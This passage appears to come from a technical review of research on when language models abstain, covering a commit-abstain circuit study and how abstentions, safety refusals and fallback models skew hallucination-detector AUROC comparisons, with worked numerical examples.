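In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same experiments on ten assistants with 3 to 14 billion parameters: two sizes each of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3, Mistral's Ministral 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4.

Each model received 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, half of them unanswerable. In KUQ, the unanswerable questions have no known answer. In SQuAD 2.0, the accompanying passage doesn't contain the answer, and in MuSiQue, a document needed for the answer is missing. None of the benchmarks tests whether a model can tell that it hasn't learned an obscure fact, and Nguyen and colleagues don't study wrong answers to answerable questions, so the study is only indirect evidence about confabulation.

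They located the circuit in three steps:

1. Before the reply begins, compare the model's score for the likeliest first token of an answer with its score for the likeliest first token of an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" or "Unclear". The difference is the margin, and a positive margin means that the model will probably answer. Its sign matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases.
2. Select 72 to 87 promising components in each model. These are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process information at each token. Multiply each component's output by an adjustable gate between 0 and 1, and tune the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
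3. Tune the gates again while pushing them all open, and once more while pushing them all closed. The circuit consists of the components whose gates resist one of these pushes.

Every model had such a circuit, containing between 2.0% and 11.8% of its components. Nguyen and colleagues say some of these components promote commitment and others promote abstention. They attribute wrong answers to commitment that builds up in earlier layers and an abstention signal that comes too late and is too weak to reverse it.

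To test this, they first tripled each group's output. The table shows averages across the ten models. Its last column can be calculated from the other two because half of the questions are unanswerable.

| Setting | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 29.6% | 32.0% | 69.2% |
| Commitment components tripled | 41.8% | 21.0% | 68.6% |
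| Abstention components tripled | 19.7% | 41.5% | 69.4% |

Both changes reduced one kind of error but increased the other, so the share of correct decisions stayed almost the same. They changed how often the models answered, but didn't make them better at choosing which questions to answer.

Removing the commitment-promoting components made the models answer more often, although one would expect them to abstain more. Of all decisions, 31.7% changed from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% changed the other way. The models also became worse at telling the two kinds of question apart. The margin's AUROC for this fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 when the researchers removed the same number of random components.

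The labels may explain this. A component counts as commitment-promoting if it raises the margin more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. It can meet that definition even if its only effect is to push the model strongly towards abstention on unanswerable questions. The paper acknowledges that the label doesn't depend on whether a component's contribution is positive or negative. The "commitment" group may therefore contain some of the most useful abstention signals.

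This weakens the part of the explanation that depends on where the two groups are in the network. Adding up the contributions to the margin layer by layer gives better evidence. Even on questions the models correctly declined, the running total favoured answering through the first 80% of the layers, then turned sharply towards abstention.

### The circuit-based policy and semantic entropy

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small network for each model to predict from the circuit's activity whether a question was answerable. A policy that abstained when the predicted probability was too low made the correct decision on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the model's own margin. It declined 12.7% of answerable questions, down from 32.0%. Together, these figures imply that it still answered about 24% of the unanswerable ones. Most of the gain came from answering more of the answerable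 questions.

Averaged over the three benchmarks, the policy's AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.91 across the models. Semantic entropy, computed from ten samples, scored between 0.42 and 0.60.

| Method | Average AUROC | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 54.9% |
| Model's own margin | 0.78 | 69.2% |
| Same kind of network on components outside the circuit | 0.76 | 69.4% |
| HaMI, a classifier trained on hidden states | 0.84 | 79.2% |
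| Circuit-based policy | 0.86 | 81.4% |

The task in this comparison was to identify unanswerable questions, so the result doesn't show that semantic entropy is bad at detecting confabulations. Consistent abstentions have a semantic entropy of 0, just as consistent correct answers do. The policy was also trained on labelled questions, which were used only to set the threshold for semantic entropy. HaMI, which was also trained on them, came within 0.03 of the policy.

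The circuit seems to contain more useful information than other parts of the model, since the same kind of network did worse on components outside it. The policy also beat the margin by an average of 6.9 percentage points on two benchmarks it wasn't trained on. But each model had its own circuit and trained policy, so these results don't show that a policy trained on Llama would work on Qwen.

### Differences between companies

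Nguyen and colleagues ran the same interventions on models from five companies, which allows a limited comparison between families. The table shows the results of removing the commitment-promoting components, as shares of all test questions.

| Model | Normally declined | Changed to answering | Changed to declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 46% | 46% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68% | 13% | 12% |
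| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 7% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 60% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 60% | 0% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 53% | 53% | 1% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 37% | 18% | 2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 44% | 45% | 0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 59% | 13% | 3% |

(The 60% for Llama 3.2 3B must be slightly wrong, since a model can't reverse more abstentions than it made.)

Removing the components turned nearly every abstention into an answer in five models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Gemma 3 4B was the only exception in that size range. Size is therefore a better predictor of the result than developer, although the number of components removed also varied, from 5 in Gemma 3 12B to 33 in Llama 3.2 3B.

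Normal abstention rates also differed more within some families than between them. The two Qwen models were 21 points apart, while the highest and lowest family averages were about 15 points apart. The make-up of the circuit doesn't explain these rates either. Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 14B have about twice as many components that promote abstention as components that promote commitment, but both declined fewer questions than average.

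Finding a circuit in all five families is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that their models decide whether to abstain in broadly similar ways. The search selects whichever components best separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and any model that abstains sensibly should have some. The study also didn't include base models, so it can't show what each company's post-training changed.

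The evidence for Claude is even more limited. The Haiku experiments show what determines whether one Claude model answers, but nobody in these studies ran the same interventions on GPT or Gemini. Those models might have an equally strong default "can't answer" signal and suppress it more readily, or they might use a different mechanism.

Training unrelated to factual knowledge may cause some of the differences between model families. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) computed separate directions in Qwen3-4B's hidden states for ambiguous questions, questions about fictional entities and harmful requests. Steering the model along one direction also changed how often it declined the other kinds of request. *H-Neurons* (2025) found that amplifying certain neurons linked to hallucination made models more willing to accept false premises, flatter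 users and follow harmful instructions. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined such neurons and confirmed that suppressing them affects accuracy, but found that other neurons also carry the hallucination signal.

A company that trains its models to refuse harmful requests more often might therefore unintentionally make them abstain more often on obscure facts. Testing this would require giving the same base model different amounts of safety training and measuring how often each version abstains on harmless factual questions.

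### Whether post-training only moves a boundary

The experiments provide stronger evidence that a model learns facts before post-training than that post-training only changes how confident the model must be to answer. Together, these two claims form a simple view of abstention.

Models seem to learn to recognise familiar entities mostly during the earlier training. Ferrando and colleagues found their features with tools trained on Gemma's base model, and the same features controlled abstention in the chat version. Haiku's behaviour also fits, since it guessed Batkin's sport when continuing text but abstained in a chat.

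Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with the assistants trained from them. They copied hidden states between runs on true and false statements to find which locations in the network affected whether the model judged a statement true. In Llama-3.1-8B, the maps of these locations for the base model and the assistant had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets. When a classifier trained to recognise true statements from the base model's hidden states was applied to the assistant's, its accuracy was within 4 percentage points of that of a classifier trained on the assistant itself.

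However, the assistant also developed new ways of representing facts during post-training. Hidden states copied from the base model nearly always worked in the assistant, but those copied from the assistant often failed in the base model. Post-training changed safety refusal much more. Removing the assistant's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's refusal direction from the assistant cut them only to 95%. Abstention might have changed in a similar way, but Du and colleagues did not test it.

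Besides moving the boundary between answers, post-training can change how well a model uses information it already has. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows this with two tasks, neither of which involves abstention. In the first, six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Post-training made the models' answers worse at separating the two, even though simple classifiers could still separate them using the models' hidden states. A general shift towards one answer didn't fully explain the decline. In the second task, judging whether negated statements were true, post-training improved the answers of several models.

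Facts can also become harder to retrieve. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) found that a base model outperformed its instruction-tuned version on every type of fact tested, and that facts the base model could recall became extremely rare in the tuned model's output, though the tuned model may still store them. By contrast, GPT-5-mini could retrieve some of the SimpleQA answers it normally withheld. A cautious model's low score could therefore reflect withheld answers, facts that have become harder to retrieve, or facts it never learned, and its abstention rate alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

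## How abstentions distort comparisons of detectors

Abstentions can alter a model's entropy scores, and they determine which wrong answers are left for a detector to find. A detector can therefore have different AUROCs on two models even if its warnings are equally reliable on both.

### When some of the samples are abstentions

Ten identical abstentions have a semantic entropy of 0, like any other repeated answer. If only some samples are abstentions, researchers can keep them as a separate group or remove them before computing the entropy.

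| Ten samples | Entropy with abstentions kept | Entropy with abstentions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten abstentions | 0 | No samples left |
| Five abstentions, five different answers | 1.50 | 1.61 |
| Five abstentions, five identical wrong answers | 0.69 | 0 |
| Nine abstentions, one answer | 0.33 | 0 |

(The 1.50 is −(0.5 × ln 0.5 + 5 × 0.1 × ln 0.1), and the 1.61 is ln 5.)

Removing the abstentions makes little difference when the other answers all differ. When the other answers are all the same, the abstentions are the only sign of uncertainty, and removing them lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0. In the last row, an extreme case, the model abstains nine times in ten. Removing those abstentions leaves only one sample, so the entropy is 0.

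Keeping the abstentions also causes a problem. A model that gives the right answer five times and abstains five times also scores 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag its correct answer. A threshold set on a model that rarely abstains could cause many more false alarms on a model that has the same knowledge but abstains often.

The wording of the abstentions can also affect the score. An entailment model may put "I don't know" and "I have no record of that drug" in separate groups, so ten abstentions could score as high as 2.30. Researchers can prevent this by identifying abstentions first and putting them all in one group. SelfCheckGPT doesn't group samples, but it would probably count each abstention as failing to support the answer being checked, which would raise that answer's score.

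### Which errors remain

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and a detector labels each answer as having low or high entropy. A more cautious version of the model abstains on 32 of the questions with high-entropy answers, including 24 that the original got wrong. It answers the others as before.

| | Answers everything | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Right, low entropy | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong, low entropy | 10 | 10 |
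| Right, high entropy | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong, high entropy | 30 | 6 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 32 |
| AUROC on the answers given | 0.79 | 0.67 |

When a detector gives only two possible scores, its AUROC is the average of its detection rate and the share of right answers it leaves unflagged. This is (30/40 + 50/60)/2, or 0.79, for the first version and (6/16 + 50/52)/2, or 0.67, for the second. The AUROC compares each wrong answer with each right one and counts a tie as half. A third of these pairs are tied in the first version and 62% in the second.

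The cautious version makes 16 errors instead of 40, yet the detector appears to work worse on it. The detector hasn't changed, and its warnings are just as reliable. In both versions, three in four high-entropy answers and one in six low-entropy answers are wrong. The AUROC falls because the cautious version abstains on most of the questions where the detector would have caught an error.

Abstention doesn't always lower the AUROC. If the model abstained at random, the AUROC would stay about the same. If it abstained on eight of the ten low-entropy errors, perhaps because it detected an unfamiliar name, the AUROC would rise to 0.89. The effect on a real model therefore depends on which answers it withholds as well as how many.

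Real models can differ this much in how often they abstain. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a matching description of 38.8% of the entities they were asked about. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, so Llama must have abstained on about 31% and Gemma on less than 3%. Researchers who ran one detector on both models would test it on very different sets of errors, even though the models got the same share right.

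### Right, wrong or neither

Researchers must also decide how to label the 32 abstentions. The table gives the AUROC on the cautious version under three labelling choices. The second column shows the result if each abstention has an entropy of 0. The third shows the result if the detector scores ordinary answers the same way but also recognises abstentions, and has learned from the labels whether to rank them as the safest or the riskiest replies.

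| Label for abstentions | Entropy alone | Entropy plus recognition of abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Counted as errors | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Counted as correct | 0.68 | 0.79 |

Both detectors are equally good at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. But if abstentions count as errors, one scores close to chance and the other scores very well, only because it can recognise "I don't know". This doesn't help users, who can already see the abstention in the reply. Results for trained classifiers are especially prone to this problem, because abstentions often use stock phrases that are easy to learn.

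Published studies use all of these conventions. Li and colleagues drop abstentions, while the CHORD paper counts them as truthful. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gives them zero for answer accuracy but also measures whether each one was appropriate.

The best label for an abstention can depend on the question. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) includes a dataset of questions about entities that don't exist. Its annotators gave 1 to replies that admitted a lack of knowledge and 0 to fabrications, which is sensible because no better answer was possible. But the AUROC on such questions measures how well the detector distinguishes abstentions from fabrications, so it isn't comparable to an AUROC from TriviaQA, where the detector has to distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

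Automatic graders don't always apply these labels correctly. *MAM-AI* (2026) tested a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. A specialised hallucination detector, Lynx-70B, flagged refusals and incomplete answers as failures, and only 36% to 57% of its flags were hallucinations. GPT-5 then sorted every flagged answer into categories, of which only contradictions and unsupported additions counted as hallucinations. The project had rejected another judge, gpt-oss-120b, partly because it also labelled refusals as hallucinations.

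Simple text matching can be worse. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) first used a grader that checked for matching text and typical refusal phrases. It was 68.8% accurate, in part because it mishandled replies such as "not a real syndrome". Their second grader, which combined automatic checks with a language model, agreed with a human on 75 of 80 replies.

### Fine-tuning that removes abstentions

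When researchers compare a model before and after training, a change in its abstentions can look like an improvement in a detector. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors on three small assistants before and after fine-tuning the assistants on 2,500 questions from each of three datasets. GPT-5-mini labelled the replies as right, wrong or not an answer, and the researchers dropped the non-answers, which included requests for more information. The table shows the results for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights.

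| Model and dataset | Non-answers before | Non-answers after | Semantic entropy's AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQ-Open | 5.87% | 0.17% | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQ-Open | 5.43% | 0.17% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B, NQ-Open | 3.77% | 0.28% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | 3.85% | 0.50% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TriviaQA | 0.35% | 0% | 0.83 | 0.87 |
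| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.05% | 0% | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SQuAD | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SQuAD | 0% | 0% | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B, SQuAD | 0% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated non-answers on the first two datasets, so the "after" results include questions that the "before" results leave out. If the fine-tuned model answers most of those questions incorrectly and with high entropy, the AUROC will rise even if the detector's scores on the other questions stay the same.

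This can't explain most of the improvement, though. The AUROC rose by an average of 0.04 in the four pairings that began with more than 3% non-answers, but by 0.07 in the five that began with almost none. The possible effect is limited even for Llama on NQ-Open, where non-answers were most common. If half of its other answers were wrong, and fine-tuning turned all 106 non-answers into wrong answers that scored above every right one, the AUROC would rise only from 0.70 to about 0.73. It actually reached 0.74 with LoRA and 0.77 when Hu and colleagues retrained all the model's weights.

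Hu and colleagues instead link the gains to more uniform answers. After fine-tuning, the length of a model's answers varied less, and semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT improved more consistently than average token entropy. Prompting Llama with ten short example answers didn't reduce this variation on NQ-Open or TriviaQA, and the detectors didn't improve. On SQuAD, where the answer appears in a supplied passage, example answers did reduce the variation, and semantic entropy's AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.77. Variation in length is only a rough measure of how varied the answers are, but it fits these results better than abstention does.

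The study drops non-answers on the grounds that they were rare overall. Its results could have been much harder to interpret if the original models had abstained on 30% of questions. The same reasoning would not hold for a comparison that included models as cautious as Claude Opus 4.5, which abstained on a third of SimpleQA.

### Expressed uncertainty as a separate class

Kim and colleagues count both abstentions and hedged answers, such as "I am not sure but maybe...", as expressed uncertainty rather than hallucination. They audited 91 papers on hallucination and found that only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as distinct from estimating uncertainty. When they surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

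They then tested seven uncertainty-based detectors, including SelfCheckGPT but not semantic entropy, on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Their labels depend on the model's replies to many variants of each question, with or without an invitation to say "I don't know".

| Label | Share of errors | Average detector score | Missed by the detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Without the invitation* | | | |
| Some variant gives the right answer | 62% | 0.43 | 36% |
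| Always wrong, never uncertain | 36% | 0.54 | 34% |
| Always wrong, sometimes uncertain | 2% | 0.61 | 23% |
| *With the invitation* | | | |
| Some variant gives the right answer | 64% | 0.42 | 36% |
| Always wrong, never uncertain | 4% | 0.42 | 50% |
| Always wrong, sometimes uncertain | 32% | 0.57 | 31% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the detectors mostly measure how much uncertainty an answer expresses, and that they treat highly uncertain answers as failures. They warn that a detector may look good simply because it flags abstentions, as in the worked example where abstentions counted as errors.

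However, the labels apply to questions, while the detectors received only the original wording of each question. A model could give a confident wrong answer to the original and express doubt only when invited to. The question would then be labeled as expressed uncertainty, even though a detector that flagged the original answer would have caught an error. The detectors' average scores also varied widely, with standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.3.

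The rise in misses from 34% to 50% looks like the same selection effect as in the 100-question example. The invitation changed the labels but not the answers the detectors scored. It moved most of the consistently wrong answers into the uncertain class and left a small group that was harder to detect. Across the two consistently wrong classes combined, the detectors missed about a third of the answers under both labelling schemes, so their performance seems not to have changed.

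Mason and Anand tested four assistants, from the OLMo, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, on 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions. A detector based on token entropy had an AUROC of 0.757 across all four. They warn that models trained to abstain will reply "I don't know" with low entropy, so the detector can't distinguish these replies from confident correct answers. They expect the detector to become less useful as models become more honest, but present this as a limitation and did not measure it.

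The similarity between abstentions and correct answers isn't always a problem. Mason and Anand count an abstention as correct if the question is unanswerable, so a low detector score is appropriate. The detector would miss an unnecessary abstention on an answerable question, but that misleads the user less than a false answer. The more serious problem is that abstentions may replace the high-entropy invented answers the detector could have caught, leaving mostly confident ones. If so, the AUROC would fall even if researchers excluded every abstention.

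### Safety refusals and fallback models

Safety refusals depend on a question's topic, not on what the model knows, so they distort comparisons differently. Suppose the model in the 100-question example never abstains, but a safety filter blocks a fifth of the answers in each group. If researchers drop the refusals, the AUROC stays at 0.79. If they count the refusals as errors with zero entropy, it falls to 0.65, even though the refusals carry no information about the detector or the model's knowledge.

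Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that several recent Claude models have safety classifiers that can decline a request, and that legitimate life-science work can trigger the biology category. Some of the standard datasets in detector research are biomedical, so a question that Llama answers could produce a safety refusal from Claude.

A declined request can return an empty reply with a code giving the reason. A program that compares only text might treat ten empty replies as ten matching answers and give them an entropy of 0. Users can avoid empty replies by letting another Claude model answer, but those answers don't come from the model being tested.

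The way testers score refusals can greatly change a benchmark result. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how they scored Claude Fable 5 when its classifiers blocked a question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI reported 93.18% accuracy when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. Opus must have correctly answered about 38% of all the questions. Neither figure measures how often Fable would have been right without the classifiers.

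Other leaderboards also contain these mixed results. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens on its overall index. Its November AA-Omniscience leaderboard marks the Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 entries "Default Fallback", so readers can at least tell that the hallucination rates for these entries may include errors by an older model.

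A fallback can also switch models partway through a test of a sampling-based detector. After one request falls back, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. It recognises a conversation by its content, so repeated copies of one question might count as the same conversation. If a classifier stopped the fourth of ten samples, the fallback model, Opus, could write that one and the remaining six. Differences between the two models' knowledge would then look like uncertainty in a single model.

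Researchers can check for these substitutions because each response includes the name of the model that produced it. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a guide to the Inspect testing software, shows how to record them. It also warns that an ordinary refusal typically scores zero, so it looks the same as a failed attempt. The guide describes a setting that reports refusals as errors instead. For a detector test, the simplest approach is to turn off fallback and put safety refusals in their own category.

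### Designs for a fairer comparison

Researchers can make models more comparable by telling them all to answer every question. In the 100-question example, the cautious version would then answer the 32 questions it had skipped, and its AUROC would return to 0.79. This instruction removes most of the selection effect, but it also produces guesses that users wouldn't normally see, and for GPT-5-mini most of those guesses are wrong.

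A new instruction can also change the answers the model would have given without it. In Hu and colleagues' tests, adding examples of short answers changed semantic entropy's AUROC on Llama by −0.03 to +0.05, even though the examples were not meant to stop the model abstaining. An AUROC from forced answers is useful for comparing how well a detector ranks different models' answers, but a threshold chosen on those answers may not suit the same models under their usual instructions.

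Stating a penalty for wrong answers is less artificial because it still lets the model abstain. Every model has the same incentive to abstain, and researchers can vary the penalty to see how coverage responds. But the models that Kalai and colleagues tested didn't follow the stated rule reliably, so two models could still abstain at different rates, and the result would depend partly on how well each one follows instructions.

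Researchers can equalize coverage without a new prompt. They withhold the less cautious model's highest-scoring answers until both models answer the same share of questions, then compare error rates. The table shows this for the 100-question example, with ties in score broken at random.

| Share of all questions answered | Error rate of the model that answers everything | Error rate of the cautious version |
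|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | Not available |
| 68% | 24% | 24% |
| 60% | 17% | 17% |
| 30% | 17% | 17% |

The two versions have the same error rate at every level of coverage that both can reach. The detector's lower AUROC on the cautious version therefore doesn't mean that users receive less reliable answers. The cautious version withholds most of the doubtful answers itself, while the detector does this for the other version.

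Models can be compared at equal coverage only up to the highest coverage that the most cautious one reaches, which was 69% for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B in *KGHaluBench*. This is also a comparison of complete systems, so a model that has learned more facts can have a lower error rate even with a worse detector. Testing only on questions that both models answered would not solve the selection problem. In the example, both versions would then have an AUROC of 0.67, because the test would exclude most of the errors that the detector catches in the first version.

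A risk-coverage curve extends the comparison to every level of coverage. To draw one, Phillips and colleagues accept answers from the lowest risk score to the highest and record the error rate among those accepted. They summarise the curve by the area between it and the curve of a perfect detector, which would withhold every wrong answer before any right one. For Ministral-8B on biomedical questions, entropy-based scores couldn't bring the error rate below 15% without withholding nearly every answer. In the 100-question example, the lowest error rate is similar, at 17%, because no threshold can separate the ten low-entropy errors from the 50 right answers with the same score.

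The curve is fair only if coverage is measured as a share of all questions. If researchers drop abstentions first, the cautious version's 68 answers count as 100% coverage, and its error rate there appears to be 24%, compared with 40% for the other version. The curve also can't show how the cautious version would have answered the questions it declined.

Phillips and colleagues also measure how far the error rate on new questions is from the target they set when choosing the threshold. Researchers who use this measure on models that abstain should report coverage with it, because a system could meet a strict target by answering very few questions.

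Reporting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately lets readers apply their own scoring rule without changing the model. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of prompts answered, the share of false claims in those answers, and a combined utility score. If each answer in the 100-question example is a single claim, the cautious version answers 68% of prompts instead of 100%, and its share of false claims falls from 40% to 24%. Its utility falls from 0.60 to 0.52, because an abstention earns no more credit than a completely false answer. On tasks that have no valid answer, such as describing a meeting between two people who lived in different centuries, abstaining earns full credit instead.

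A count of abstentions still doesn't show how many of them were necessary. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* therefore identifies the questions each model can answer correctly under a baseline prompt, then measures how often the model abstains on them. In the example, the cautious version abstains on 8 of the 60 questions it could have answered correctly (13%) and 24 of the 40 it would have got wrong (60%), so its abstentions are fairly well targeted.

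Running each model twice on the same questions, once with its normal instructions and once with a requirement to answer, would combine the strengths of these designs. The forced run would show whether the detector ranks both models' answers equally well, and the normal run would show coverage and the error rate that users face. If a detector had similar AUROCs on Claude and Llama in the forced run but not in the normal one, the most likely explanation would be differences in abstention. A gap in both runs would suggest that the answers differ, for example because one model has a larger share of repeated errors.
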